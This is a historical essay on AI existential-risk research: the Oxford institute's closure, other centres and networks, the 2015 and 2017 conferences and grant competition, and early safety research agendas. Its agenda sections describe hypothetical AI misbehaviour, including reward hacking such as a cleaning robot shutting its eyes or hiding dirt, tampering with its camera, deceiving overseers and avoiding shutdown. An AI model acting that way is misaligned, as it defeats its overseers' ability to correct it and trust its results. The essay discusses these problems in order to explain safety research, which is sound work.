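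The institute belonged to that faculty, which had to approve its appointments and process its grants. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Hiring senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the effort needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

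The university has been much less forthcoming. In a statement printed in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution and predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue the work. Bostrom, who directed the institute throughout, says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

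The journalist Tom Ough's interviews in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) suggest that both sides were at fault. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's training programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. The institute also persuaded Open Philanthropy to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor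 to give it more autonomy, which seems to have annoyed the university further.

None of these offences seems serious enough to explain a closure, but they suggest that the institute had few friends in the faculty when it needed them. Sandberg's list of failures includes that he and his colleagues did not invest enough in university politics.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology along with an email from 1996 in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze was already more than two years old when he published the email, so the email cannot have started the institute's decline,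 but the suspension left a shrinking institute without its director for months.

The underlying problem was probably that the institute and the faculty valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while his colleagues wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". Most of the institute's researchers were not philosophers, and it had grown larger than the faculty that housed it. A department has little reason to handle paperwork that takes hundreds of emails when the research does not count towards its own success. Donors could not solve this, because they could not make Oxford hire anybody, however much money they offered. One of the institute's researchers found a philanthropist willing to fund a worldwide expansion of his COVID-19 forecasts, but accepting the grant proved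 too complicated and the expansion never happened.

The Oxford institute's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of the institute considered leaving too, or joining an Oxford college or the physics department. Staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, and they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. The group stayed too long partly because the university gave it respectability, which Price had also sought in Cambridge.

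More tact and more conventional research might not have saved it. Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more orthodox neighbour that studied how to do the most good, had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, but that institute also closed eight months after his article appeared. Its farewell notice lists many papers in good philosophy and economics journals, 20 academic workshops, and former trainees at Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The notice doesn't explain the closure, so the cause may have been quite different.

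Cambridge's centre has had an easier time with its hosts. Two of its founders were already among the university's most senior scholars. Its first host was a research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, where people from different disciplines were expected to work together. The philosophers who submitted its work to the national assessment also stood to gain from its success. Since 2023 it and the Leverhulme centre have been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which was created for this kind of research. The institute is a more supportive host, but the centre still has to raise much of its own funding.

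### A newer centre at Carnegie Mellon

Universities have continued to open centres, some of them now in departments that build AI. CoRe Safe AI (short for Conceptual Research on Safe AI), at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, aims to revive conceptual work on safety and keep it informed by how current systems behave, an unusual purpose for a computer science centre. Its founders argue that early safety work either dealt with the machines of the day, such as self-driving cars, or reasoned abstractly about agents and intelligence explosions. Capable chatbots then made it possible to run experiments on alignment. The founders welcome these experiments but worry that researchers who study only today's systems will miss the next problem.

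Putting the centre in a computer science department is a sensible correction, since MIRI's mathematicians were criticised for having too little contact with real machine learning. It may also make it easier to hire computer scientists. But the money comes from a familiar source, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was also the largest funder of the Oxford institute and paid for the launch of the Berkeley centre. Being in a computer science department does not protect the centre if that one funder changes its mind.

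### Networks without a campus

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett took a cheaper approach in 2011 when they founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States. It has no campus, and its people work from wherever they live. To meet other researchers, Baum and Barrett organised sessions on global catastrophes at the annual meetings of the Society for Risk Analysis, whose members study dangers such as toxic chemicals, floods and terrorism. The society already had the rooms, the programme and an audience that knew how to estimate probabilities, so the two founders could in effect recruit from an established field.

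In the autumn of 2017, the mathematician Olle Häggström brought existential risk researchers from several countries to Gothenburg, Sweden, for a two-month guest programme at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. Sandberg was its scientific leader. The programme gave visitors time to work together, whereas a conference session of an hour or two is only long enough to interest people. Visitors could argue every day and still return to their own jobs, and the host universities did not have to create any permanent posts. The drawback of such a programme is that everybody leaves and the group has to keep going by email.

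The two models, university centres and international networks, have begun to mix. Cambridge's centre used a second grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for "A Science of Global Risk", a project in which its researchers work with collaborators around the world.

The Future of Life Institute runs a network of professors and other AI researchers who work on AI existential safety or want to. It also offers fellowships to doctoral students and postdocs in the subject. Members keep their existing employers, so no single department can close the network. A network with members in dozens of departments and money to give away has to decide whose work qualifies, whereas a university centre can define its subject as whatever its staff study.

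### What counts as AI existential safety research

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* answers that question in a page or so. Research can qualify in two ways:

1. It analyses the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which kinds of research could reduce the risk.
2. It is technical research that could, if successful, help to bring the existential risk from very powerful AI down to extremely low levels.

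The first category includes listing technical problems whose solutions would make people safer, or arguing that someone else's list is misguided. The second includes making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, giving them goals that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from hackers.

Work on preventing smaller disasters, such as car crashes or racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically count, and neither does work on making AI more capable in general. Either can qualify if the researchers do it as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" the results to existential risk.

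Suppose a team builds a detector that examines the internals of a language model for signs that it is deceiving its overseers, then checks whether the detector still works in situations unlike those in the model's training. This project fits the definition fairly easily. The definition covers interpretability research to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system's behaviour in new situations could be catastrophic, and it lists deception of overseers as a danger.

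A second team teaches self-driving cars, trained on dry roads, to recognise pedestrians in snow. The technical difficulty is similar, since both teams want a system to stay reliable in conditions that its training did not cover. But the definition gives collision avoidance as an example of work that doesn't count by default, because a car crash does not threaten humanity. The team could qualify without changing its experiments if it explained how its method would carry over to much more powerful systems and how it would test this.

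A test based on subject matter alone would be worse than this one, because early research is often far from its eventual use, and admitting only work on catastrophes would exclude much of the useful groundwork. But somebody has to judge whether a plan is sincere and plausible, and a grant applicant can write a plausible plan quickly.

A more serious gap is political work. A political scientist who designs a treaty to stop countries racing to build dangerous AI isn't doing technical research, so she can't qualify in the second way. She qualifies in the first only if she also analyses how such a race might end in catastrophe. In 2003 Hibbard complained that politics was being neglected, and the Oxford institute's researchers later concluded that solving the technical problem might not be enough. A community of computer scientists can reasonably specialise, but its definition is too narrow to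 cover everyone working to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### How international is the field?

By 2018, the list of places studying existential risk was wide-ranging, but the published research was less impressive. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed a Global Survivability institute at Kyoto University, a law group in Freiburg, and courses or workshops in Copenhagen and Gothenburg and at Warwick and Harvard.

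For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a large open catalogue of academic work in July 2024 for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents, many of which used the words in an unrelated sense, such as a threat to a person's life from illness. To remove these, the team used a program to group documents that cited the same sources, then discarded the groups that most team members thought irrelevant. Ten groups remained, with AI the largest subject and climate change close behind.

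The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but the field is still small, and some of those documents mention the risks only in passing. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially, but very little came from outside the rich countries of the OECD. About three-quarters of the authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific. Jehn and colleagues found no journal that covers the whole subject. They also note that because the main institutes are concentrated in two countries, people elsewhere find it hard to enter the field.

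The word "international" is therefore accurate only in a weak sense. The method probably exaggerates the imbalance, because a search for two English phrases will miss most work in Chinese or Japanese. It also misses people who study the same dangers under another name, including many AI safety engineers who never write "existential risk" in a paper. Several members of the team work for the organisations whose output they were counting, and they decided what was relevant. Their decisions could have affected the boundaries of the field, but are unlikely to have created the American and British majority.

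The study also allows a rough comparison between centres and networks. The two most prolific authors were Baum and David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. Neither man's organisation belongs to a university. But the works that Jehn and colleagues judged most influential were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković, and *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of existential risks by the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom wrote the paper before he founded the Oxford institute. Both books came out while he and Ord worked there, though Ćirković was in Belgrade.

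## 2015–2017: the Puerto Rico conference and the first grant competition

In the summer of 2014, institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley were studying AI risk, but few of their members built AI systems for a living. By MIRI's estimate, fewer than five people anywhere were working full-time on alignment.

The Future of Life Institute started that year in the Boston area and tried to interest the people who actually built such systems. Its founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; and Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded the Cambridge centre. In 2015 it was still run entirely by volunteers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, he wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to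 be and agree on research they could start at once.

### A weekend in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, and most AI researchers would have recognised nearly all of them. The members included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, as well as Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London.

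The group photograph shows 79 people. At least ten worked for Google, including DeepMind, and about a dozen came from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and MIRI. The rest included university AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors, as well as Vernor Vinge, Bill Hibbard and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants needed permission to repeat what others had said. The organisers did not announce the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong. Professors could therefore discuss superintelligence there without being named in sensational press coverage.

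One of the four main sessions was about an intelligence explosion, the subject most likely to put sceptics off. On Saturday, after a morning of overview talks, economists discussed jobs. On Sunday morning, researchers from DeepMind, the start-up Vicarious and Carnegie Mellon discussed how and when somebody might build human-level AI. Questions about the machines' goals were left for the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks there, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Monday morning was about law and ethics.

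Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of the institute's next conference, half-jokingly explains the appeal of a timetable like this. Guests could tell their friends they were going to hear about unemployment, and that they had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be there. This was one guest's interpretation of the later event, but it fits the 2015 programme just as well.

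Nate Soares of MIRI arrived at the conference expecting to have to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous. Instead, he found that people quickly agreed there were hard problems ahead and wanted to work on them together. He called the conference the turning point for the field. He wrote this the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, so he had some reason to sound optimistic, and the conference's privacy rules make it hard to check his impression against anyone else's.

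### The letter and the gift

Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with an attached list of research priorities. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* mentions more than 6,000 signatures, and the total later passed 8,000. Signing took little effort and didn't require believing that AI might cause human extinction. Still, the attached list cited MIRI's work extensively, so prominent AI researchers were now publicly associating themselves with problems that most of their colleagues had ignored.

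On 15 January the institute announced that Musk was giving it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Tegmark called the news of the gift the climax of the conference, so the participants evidently heard it before the public did. The gift was about six times what MIRI spent in 2015.

### Three hundred applicants

The institute called for proposals a week later. By the end of March it had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced awards totalling about $7 million to 37 teams.

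Musk's gift supplied $6 million of this. The other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, which was then part of GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff read the applications, decided that good ones would otherwise go unfunded, and paid for all the remaining proposals that the panel considered strongest. They also worried that good scientists whose proposals were rejected might never try the subject again.

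Open Philanthropy's contribution also solved a problem with the schedule of Musk's donation, which had to go out in three equal parts of $2 million a year. Funding a one-year project from the first part would leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years, so the institute could hardly give away the full sum unless every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Its programme officer Howie Lempel also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to cover a longer period.

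The winners' subjects were much more varied than MIRI's:

- Three teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them.
- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions.
- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, the president of AAAI, studied how a system could notice that something was unlike anything in its training.
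- Benya Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.
- Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of weapons.
- Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of all the money, for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, received one of the smaller grants, $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to pay for a part-time researcher for a year.

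Almost everyone involved knew everyone else. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the administration, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. GiveWell disclosed, among other ties, that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and that Soares, whose organisation had applied twice, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell's staff thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring insiders or established academics. This is some reassurance, but the staff themselves had conflicts of interest.

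They were more critical of how the institute had treated applicants. The timetable was rushed, and some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, which gave large laboratories little reason to write a long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did not reappear in the second round. GiveWell suspected that this was partly why the winners included so little deep learning, which was already the most successful branch of AI.

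### Did the grants work?

The fullest published evaluation is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). After a year and a half, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The Future of Life Institute supplied these figures, and "taken part in" could include minimal involvement.

Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding itself, and probably would not have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy was less impressed by the six projects on policy and strategy, and thought eight grants had gone to effective altruists who might well have done similar work anyway. Nobody had examined the projects in depth, so Dewey had little confidence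 in these ratings, and he had also helped to run the competition he was assessing.

Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers were relabelling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. It was also surprised that many projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. The small grants may have encouraged the relabelling, because a professor with that much money can more easily add a paragraph about safety to a paper than start a new line of research.

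Some of the benefits came from outside the projects. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research in computing, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language similar to the institute's. Such language could matter more than a few dozen papers, because the foundation funds researchers who would never apply to a charity concerned with human extinction.

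It is harder to say whether grantees stayed with the subject. In January 2017 the institute held a two-day workshop for them, and the programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists 25 people giving talks about their grants. Their attendance is weak evidence of lasting interest, because the grants still had more than a year to run and people usually attend their funder's meetings. The clearest cases of lasting commitment are people like Paul Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI, and Owain Evans, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, but both were working on these questions before Musk's donation. Russell, who founded his centre at Berkeley during the grant period, is the best example of an established professor who made AI safety his main subject, but he had also spoken about the risk before the competition.

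### Asilomar and the 23 principles

A larger conference followed immediately after the workshop at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. About 150 people came, including some well-known sceptics who had missed the Puerto Rico conference: Andrew Ng; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The organisers again gave superintelligence one afternoon. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) describes a panel of nine who each had to say whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes, then Musk said no and everybody laughed. Their agreement is less impressive given that the panel included Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell and Kurzweil. Ng spoke instead on a panel about automation, and LeCun and Etzioni on one about human-level AI.

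One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on safety research. Slate Star Codex retells its story of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. If there were many such people, a conference could change behaviour without changing opinions, by letting them find out about each other. The blogger thought the organisers had done a great job of making everyone believe that everyone agreed, whether or not they did.

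The conference is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers chose them:

1. They collected opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into a draft list.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, proposed new ones and sometimes produced several competing versions.
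4. All the participants then said which versions they supported, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90% support.

Twenty-three principles made the final list, covering research, ethics and longer-term issues. One was that designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values, and another was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

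A threshold of 90% favours sentences that people can agree with for different reasons. The Capability Caution principle advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there was no consensus. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, signed and took this as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed, and agreed with the sentence because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come soon, and he was much more worried about unemployment and terrorists.

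Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and reported that people at some tables rolled their eyes at them while people at others nearly came to blows. A few weeks later, Hibbard (2017), who had attended the 2015 conference, objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the principles on transparency were much too narrow because they covered only the reasons for harm and for judicial decisions. He wanted openness about what advanced systems were for and how they worked.

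### Why researchers listened this time

Well-known conveners helped attract people. A scientist who would have ignored an invitation from Yudkowsky might accept one from Russell or Demis Hassabis. But eminence had not been enough to persuade researchers before. The AAAI panel of 2009 also had eminent conveners, and its members stayed sceptical. Norvig had spoken at the Singularity Summit without persuading the profession. The 2015 conference differed because its conveners included the heads of a company trying to build general AI, and because people from the risk institutes, who were absent in 2009, were there to make their case.

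The milder wording probably explains much of the letter's popularity. Thousands of people can support "robust and beneficial" AI, including those who think an intelligence explosion is nonsense. The wording does less to explain why attitudes changed between 2009 and 2015, because the AAAI panel's members already favoured some safety research and could have signed a very similar letter in 2009. The vagueness was also bound to attract some relabelled work, because almost any AI researcher could answer the call.

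Progress in deep learning fits the timing better, and Selman gave most of the credit to advances in machine vision. Google bought DeepMind a year before the Puerto Rico conference, and between the two conferences DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best Go player of the previous decade. Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind revealed the program, LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

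But if progress alone were enough to cause worry, the researchers closest to it should have been the most worried, and they disagreed about the risk. At a dinner in November 2014, LeCun tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Etzioni still called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists in March 2018, more than a year after he went to Asilomar. Deep learning seems to have made the question respectable, but not to have settled it.

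None of this would have produced 300 applications in about two months without Musk's money. The Singularity Institute had wanted to offer large cash prizes in 2011, but it lacked both the money and a clear statement of the problems. Within a single month in 2015, researchers got a list of problems and a chance of funding to work on them.

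## 2014–2020: research agendas and how they chose their problems

A research agenda gives newcomers a first problem to work on, gives funders something to compare proposals with, and defines the scope of the field. Defining the scope causes the most trouble. Few researchers will fit within a scope drawn tightly around human extinction, but almost anyone working on AI can claim to fit a loose one. Five agendas published between December 2014 and June 2020 had quite different scopes.

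### Theory before the machine

MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014 with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, for people with a taste for logic and theoretical computer science. MIRI later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and added six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography to guide researchers who wanted to make an early start.

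Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because it already had an active research community. They also wanted work that would specifically help people build aligned systems, since many researchers were already trying to make AI more capable.

Their most unusual test for choosing a problem was whether it could be left to machines. They expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research. Such a system would have good reasons to improve its own vision or grasp of language, so safety researchers could ignore those subjects. But they thought it would be foolish to ask a machine with a reason to deceive its makers how to remove that reason.

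Six topics passed:

- realistic world models: how a machine should learn about a world that it is itself part of
- decision theory: what makes one of the available actions the best
- logical uncertainty: how to reason when you know exactly how a complicated contraption works but can't calculate what it will do
- Vingean reflection, named after Vernor Vinge: how a machine can trust a successor too clever for it to predict
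- error tolerance: how to build a machine that lets people correct it
- value learning: how a machine can learn what people want.

Under these headings they stated fifteen open problems, most of them in two or three sentences. One is "ontology identification". Suppose you want to score a machine by how much diamond it makes. If the score depends on what the machine sees, the machine can get a perfect score by tampering with its camera. The score must therefore depend on the world itself, and the best available description of the world is the machine's own model. Diamond is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, so the designers have to find the carbon atoms in that model. But the model may be a program the machine has put together to predict its observations, and it may have no part that corresponds neatly to an atom. Even if the designers find the atoms, the machine may later adopt a better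 theory of physics in which atoms are no longer basic objects, and then the definition of diamond may no longer refer to anything. Diamond is also an easy case, because people mostly want things like happiness, which nobody can define by listing atoms.

Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract approach with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching every possible sequence of moves and replies. No computer can complete that search, but programmers who understood the ideal could judge how well a practical shortcut approximated it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

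A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that this order was possible. The commenter thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Deep learning has mostly borne this out. Soares and Fallenstein knew that engineers often build things before anyone understands them, but thought this too dangerous when lives were at stake. They also admitted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, as any work done far in advance might.

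### The home-insurance argument

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the list that accompanied the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference. They published it in *AI Magazine*, where any AI researcher might come across it, and they also wanted to interest economists, lawyers and philosophers. They chose problems loosely, accepting anything that might help make AI robust and beneficial, and repeatedly said that their lists were only examples.

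The short-term half of the document begins with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then sorts the computer science under four headings:

- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how can I stop other people from tampering with it?
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The long-term half uses the same four headings, and most of MIRI's topics appear under them. This arrangement was clever because a reader who had just agreed that self-driving cars need verification would read about self-improving machines a few pages later as a harder case of the same problem.

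Russell and colleagues explained validity using the usual form of a safety proof: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even with a flawless proof, the system can still do harm, because the real world may not satisfy φ or ψ may be the wrong requirement. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner require it to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its container, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The designers should have required a clean floor instead. Nobody can prove in advance that ψ is the right requirement, because that would take a separate formal definition of "beneficial", and there isn't one.

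They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses although a fire is unlikely, and a modest investment in safety research likewise makes sense if the chance of very capable AI is more than negligible. They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given how badly experts had predicted before. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

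The argument is sound, but it supports only modest spending and doesn't show which research to fund. Homeowners know what their insurance covers, but in 2015 nobody knew whether work on verification or decision theory would help against a superintelligent machine. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues vigorously denied.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

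*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was the first agenda written specifically for people who train neural networks. Amodei, Olah and their four colleagues, including Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. Christiano had attended MIRI's workshops and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's competition.

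"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. It covers only accidents, in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does something harmful that nobody intended. The paper leaves out misuse, privacy, fairness and economic effects, though it expresses support for work on them. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate all five problems.

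| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specifies the wrong goal | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| The designer specifies the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Shut its eyes, because it earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| The designer can't afford to check the goal often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it can rarely ask whether somebody wants it |
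| The goal is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens |
| The goal is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory |

Scalable oversight has probably mattered most since then. Suppose the designer wants the owner to be happy with the office after inspecting it for several hours. The robot needs many attempts to learn, and nobody can spend hours inspecting each one. The designer could use quicker signals, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible, but then the robot may learn to sweep the dirt under the rug.

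Amodei and colleagues proposed a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the machine sees its reward after only a small fraction of its attempts but must do well on all of them. It can use the few real rewards to learn which easily obtained signals predict them and when those predictions fail. Sweeping dirt under the rug pleases the owner for a moment, but a long inspection would find the dirt, so a machine that had learned to predict the result of that inspection would have no reason to hide it. In a more ambitious version, the machine chooses when to request the real reward. They suggested a first experiment in which a program learns to play Atari games while being shown the score only a handful of times.

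"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that reward hacking has general causes and isn't just a series of careless mistakes. One cause is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily probably cleaned more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain instead of cleaning.

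### From superintelligence to a vase

The technical agendas all include the problem of stopping a machine from changing more of the world than its task requires. Each agenda's version of the problem depends on its expected readers.

Soares and Fallenstein called the problem "domesticity". They asked how anyone could tell a superintelligent machine to leave the physical world alone when its own memory chips are physical, and how to confine it to its own hardware without letting it turn its motherboard into a radio. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had reported a similar case in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the algorithm produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signals of nearby computers. Even a perfectly confined machine would affect the world, because its programmers would read its output and act on it.

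In part of a sentence, Russell and colleagues mentioned "domestic" goals of limited scope as one possible way to stop a machine from gathering resources, and proposed experiments on simple systems that tend to gather them.

Amodei and colleagues gave it several pages and renamed it "avoiding negative side effects", crediting Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute with an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". Their machine has to move a box across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also contains sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. They therefore looked for a general penalty and found a difficulty with each candidate:

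1. Penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its state at the start, s₀. The robot will then also try to stop everybody else from changing anything.
2. Compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Other people's changes then cancel out. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may cause an accident.
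3. Penalise the robot's power to cause changes. One measure of this is "empowerment", roughly the amount of information that its choice of actions can transmit to the future state of its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, although it has changed nothing important.

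The first two penalties also depend on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan may count as something that never changes or as something that changes all the time.

The new wording also changed which solutions seemed reasonable. Soares and Fallenstein had little faith in penalties because they predicted that a machine penalised for deception would mislead people in ways the technical definition of deception didn't cover. Amodei and colleagues treated a penalty as the natural first experiment. Both were right about the machine they had in mind, since a cleaning robot can't study the wording of its penalty and a superintelligence could. We can therefore learn about superintelligence from an experiment with vases only if the method would still work on a machine clever enough to look for loopholes.

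As their audiences widened, the agendas gave less space to the related problem of machines that resist correction, although it was the problem most closely connected to people losing control of AI. Soares and Fallenstein made it one of their six topics because they thought an intelligent machine would by default have reasons to manipulate its operators. Russell and colleagues gave it a paragraph, explaining that a machine would "rationally avoid" being switched off and that research on "corrigible" systems, which accept correction, looked feasible. Amodei and colleagues, who had the most practical audience, mentioned shutdown only in brackets, as "an interesting problem in its own right", while discussing side effects.

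### Politics gets its own agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) addressed the political questions. Allan Dafoe directed the Future of Humanity Institute's governance group, GovAI, which had five full-time researchers that year. In its annual report, GovAI described his agenda as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field's problems.

Dafoe divided all the work needed for beneficial AI into safety, which concerns how people build the systems, and governance, which concerns the institutions around them. Governance includes the work of researchers who design treaties, whom the Future of Life Institute's definition of existential safety research nearly leaves out. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks, many of them effective altruists, so he could say openly that misaligned AI might lead to human extinction.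 He also worried about permanent totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition so fierce that everyone has to sacrifice what they value to keep up.

He advised researchers to prefer questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and that suited their own skills and interests. But he refused to rank his questions, and his simplest advice was to start with whichever ones "most grab you". That is much more useful to a graduate student looking for a thesis than to a funder choosing between two proposals.

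The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe explained by comparing them to planning a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what is possible, which for a city depends on things like the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the conflicting aims of the people involved, who in a city include developers and residents. "Ideal governance" corresponds to the kind of city everyone would build if they could agree.

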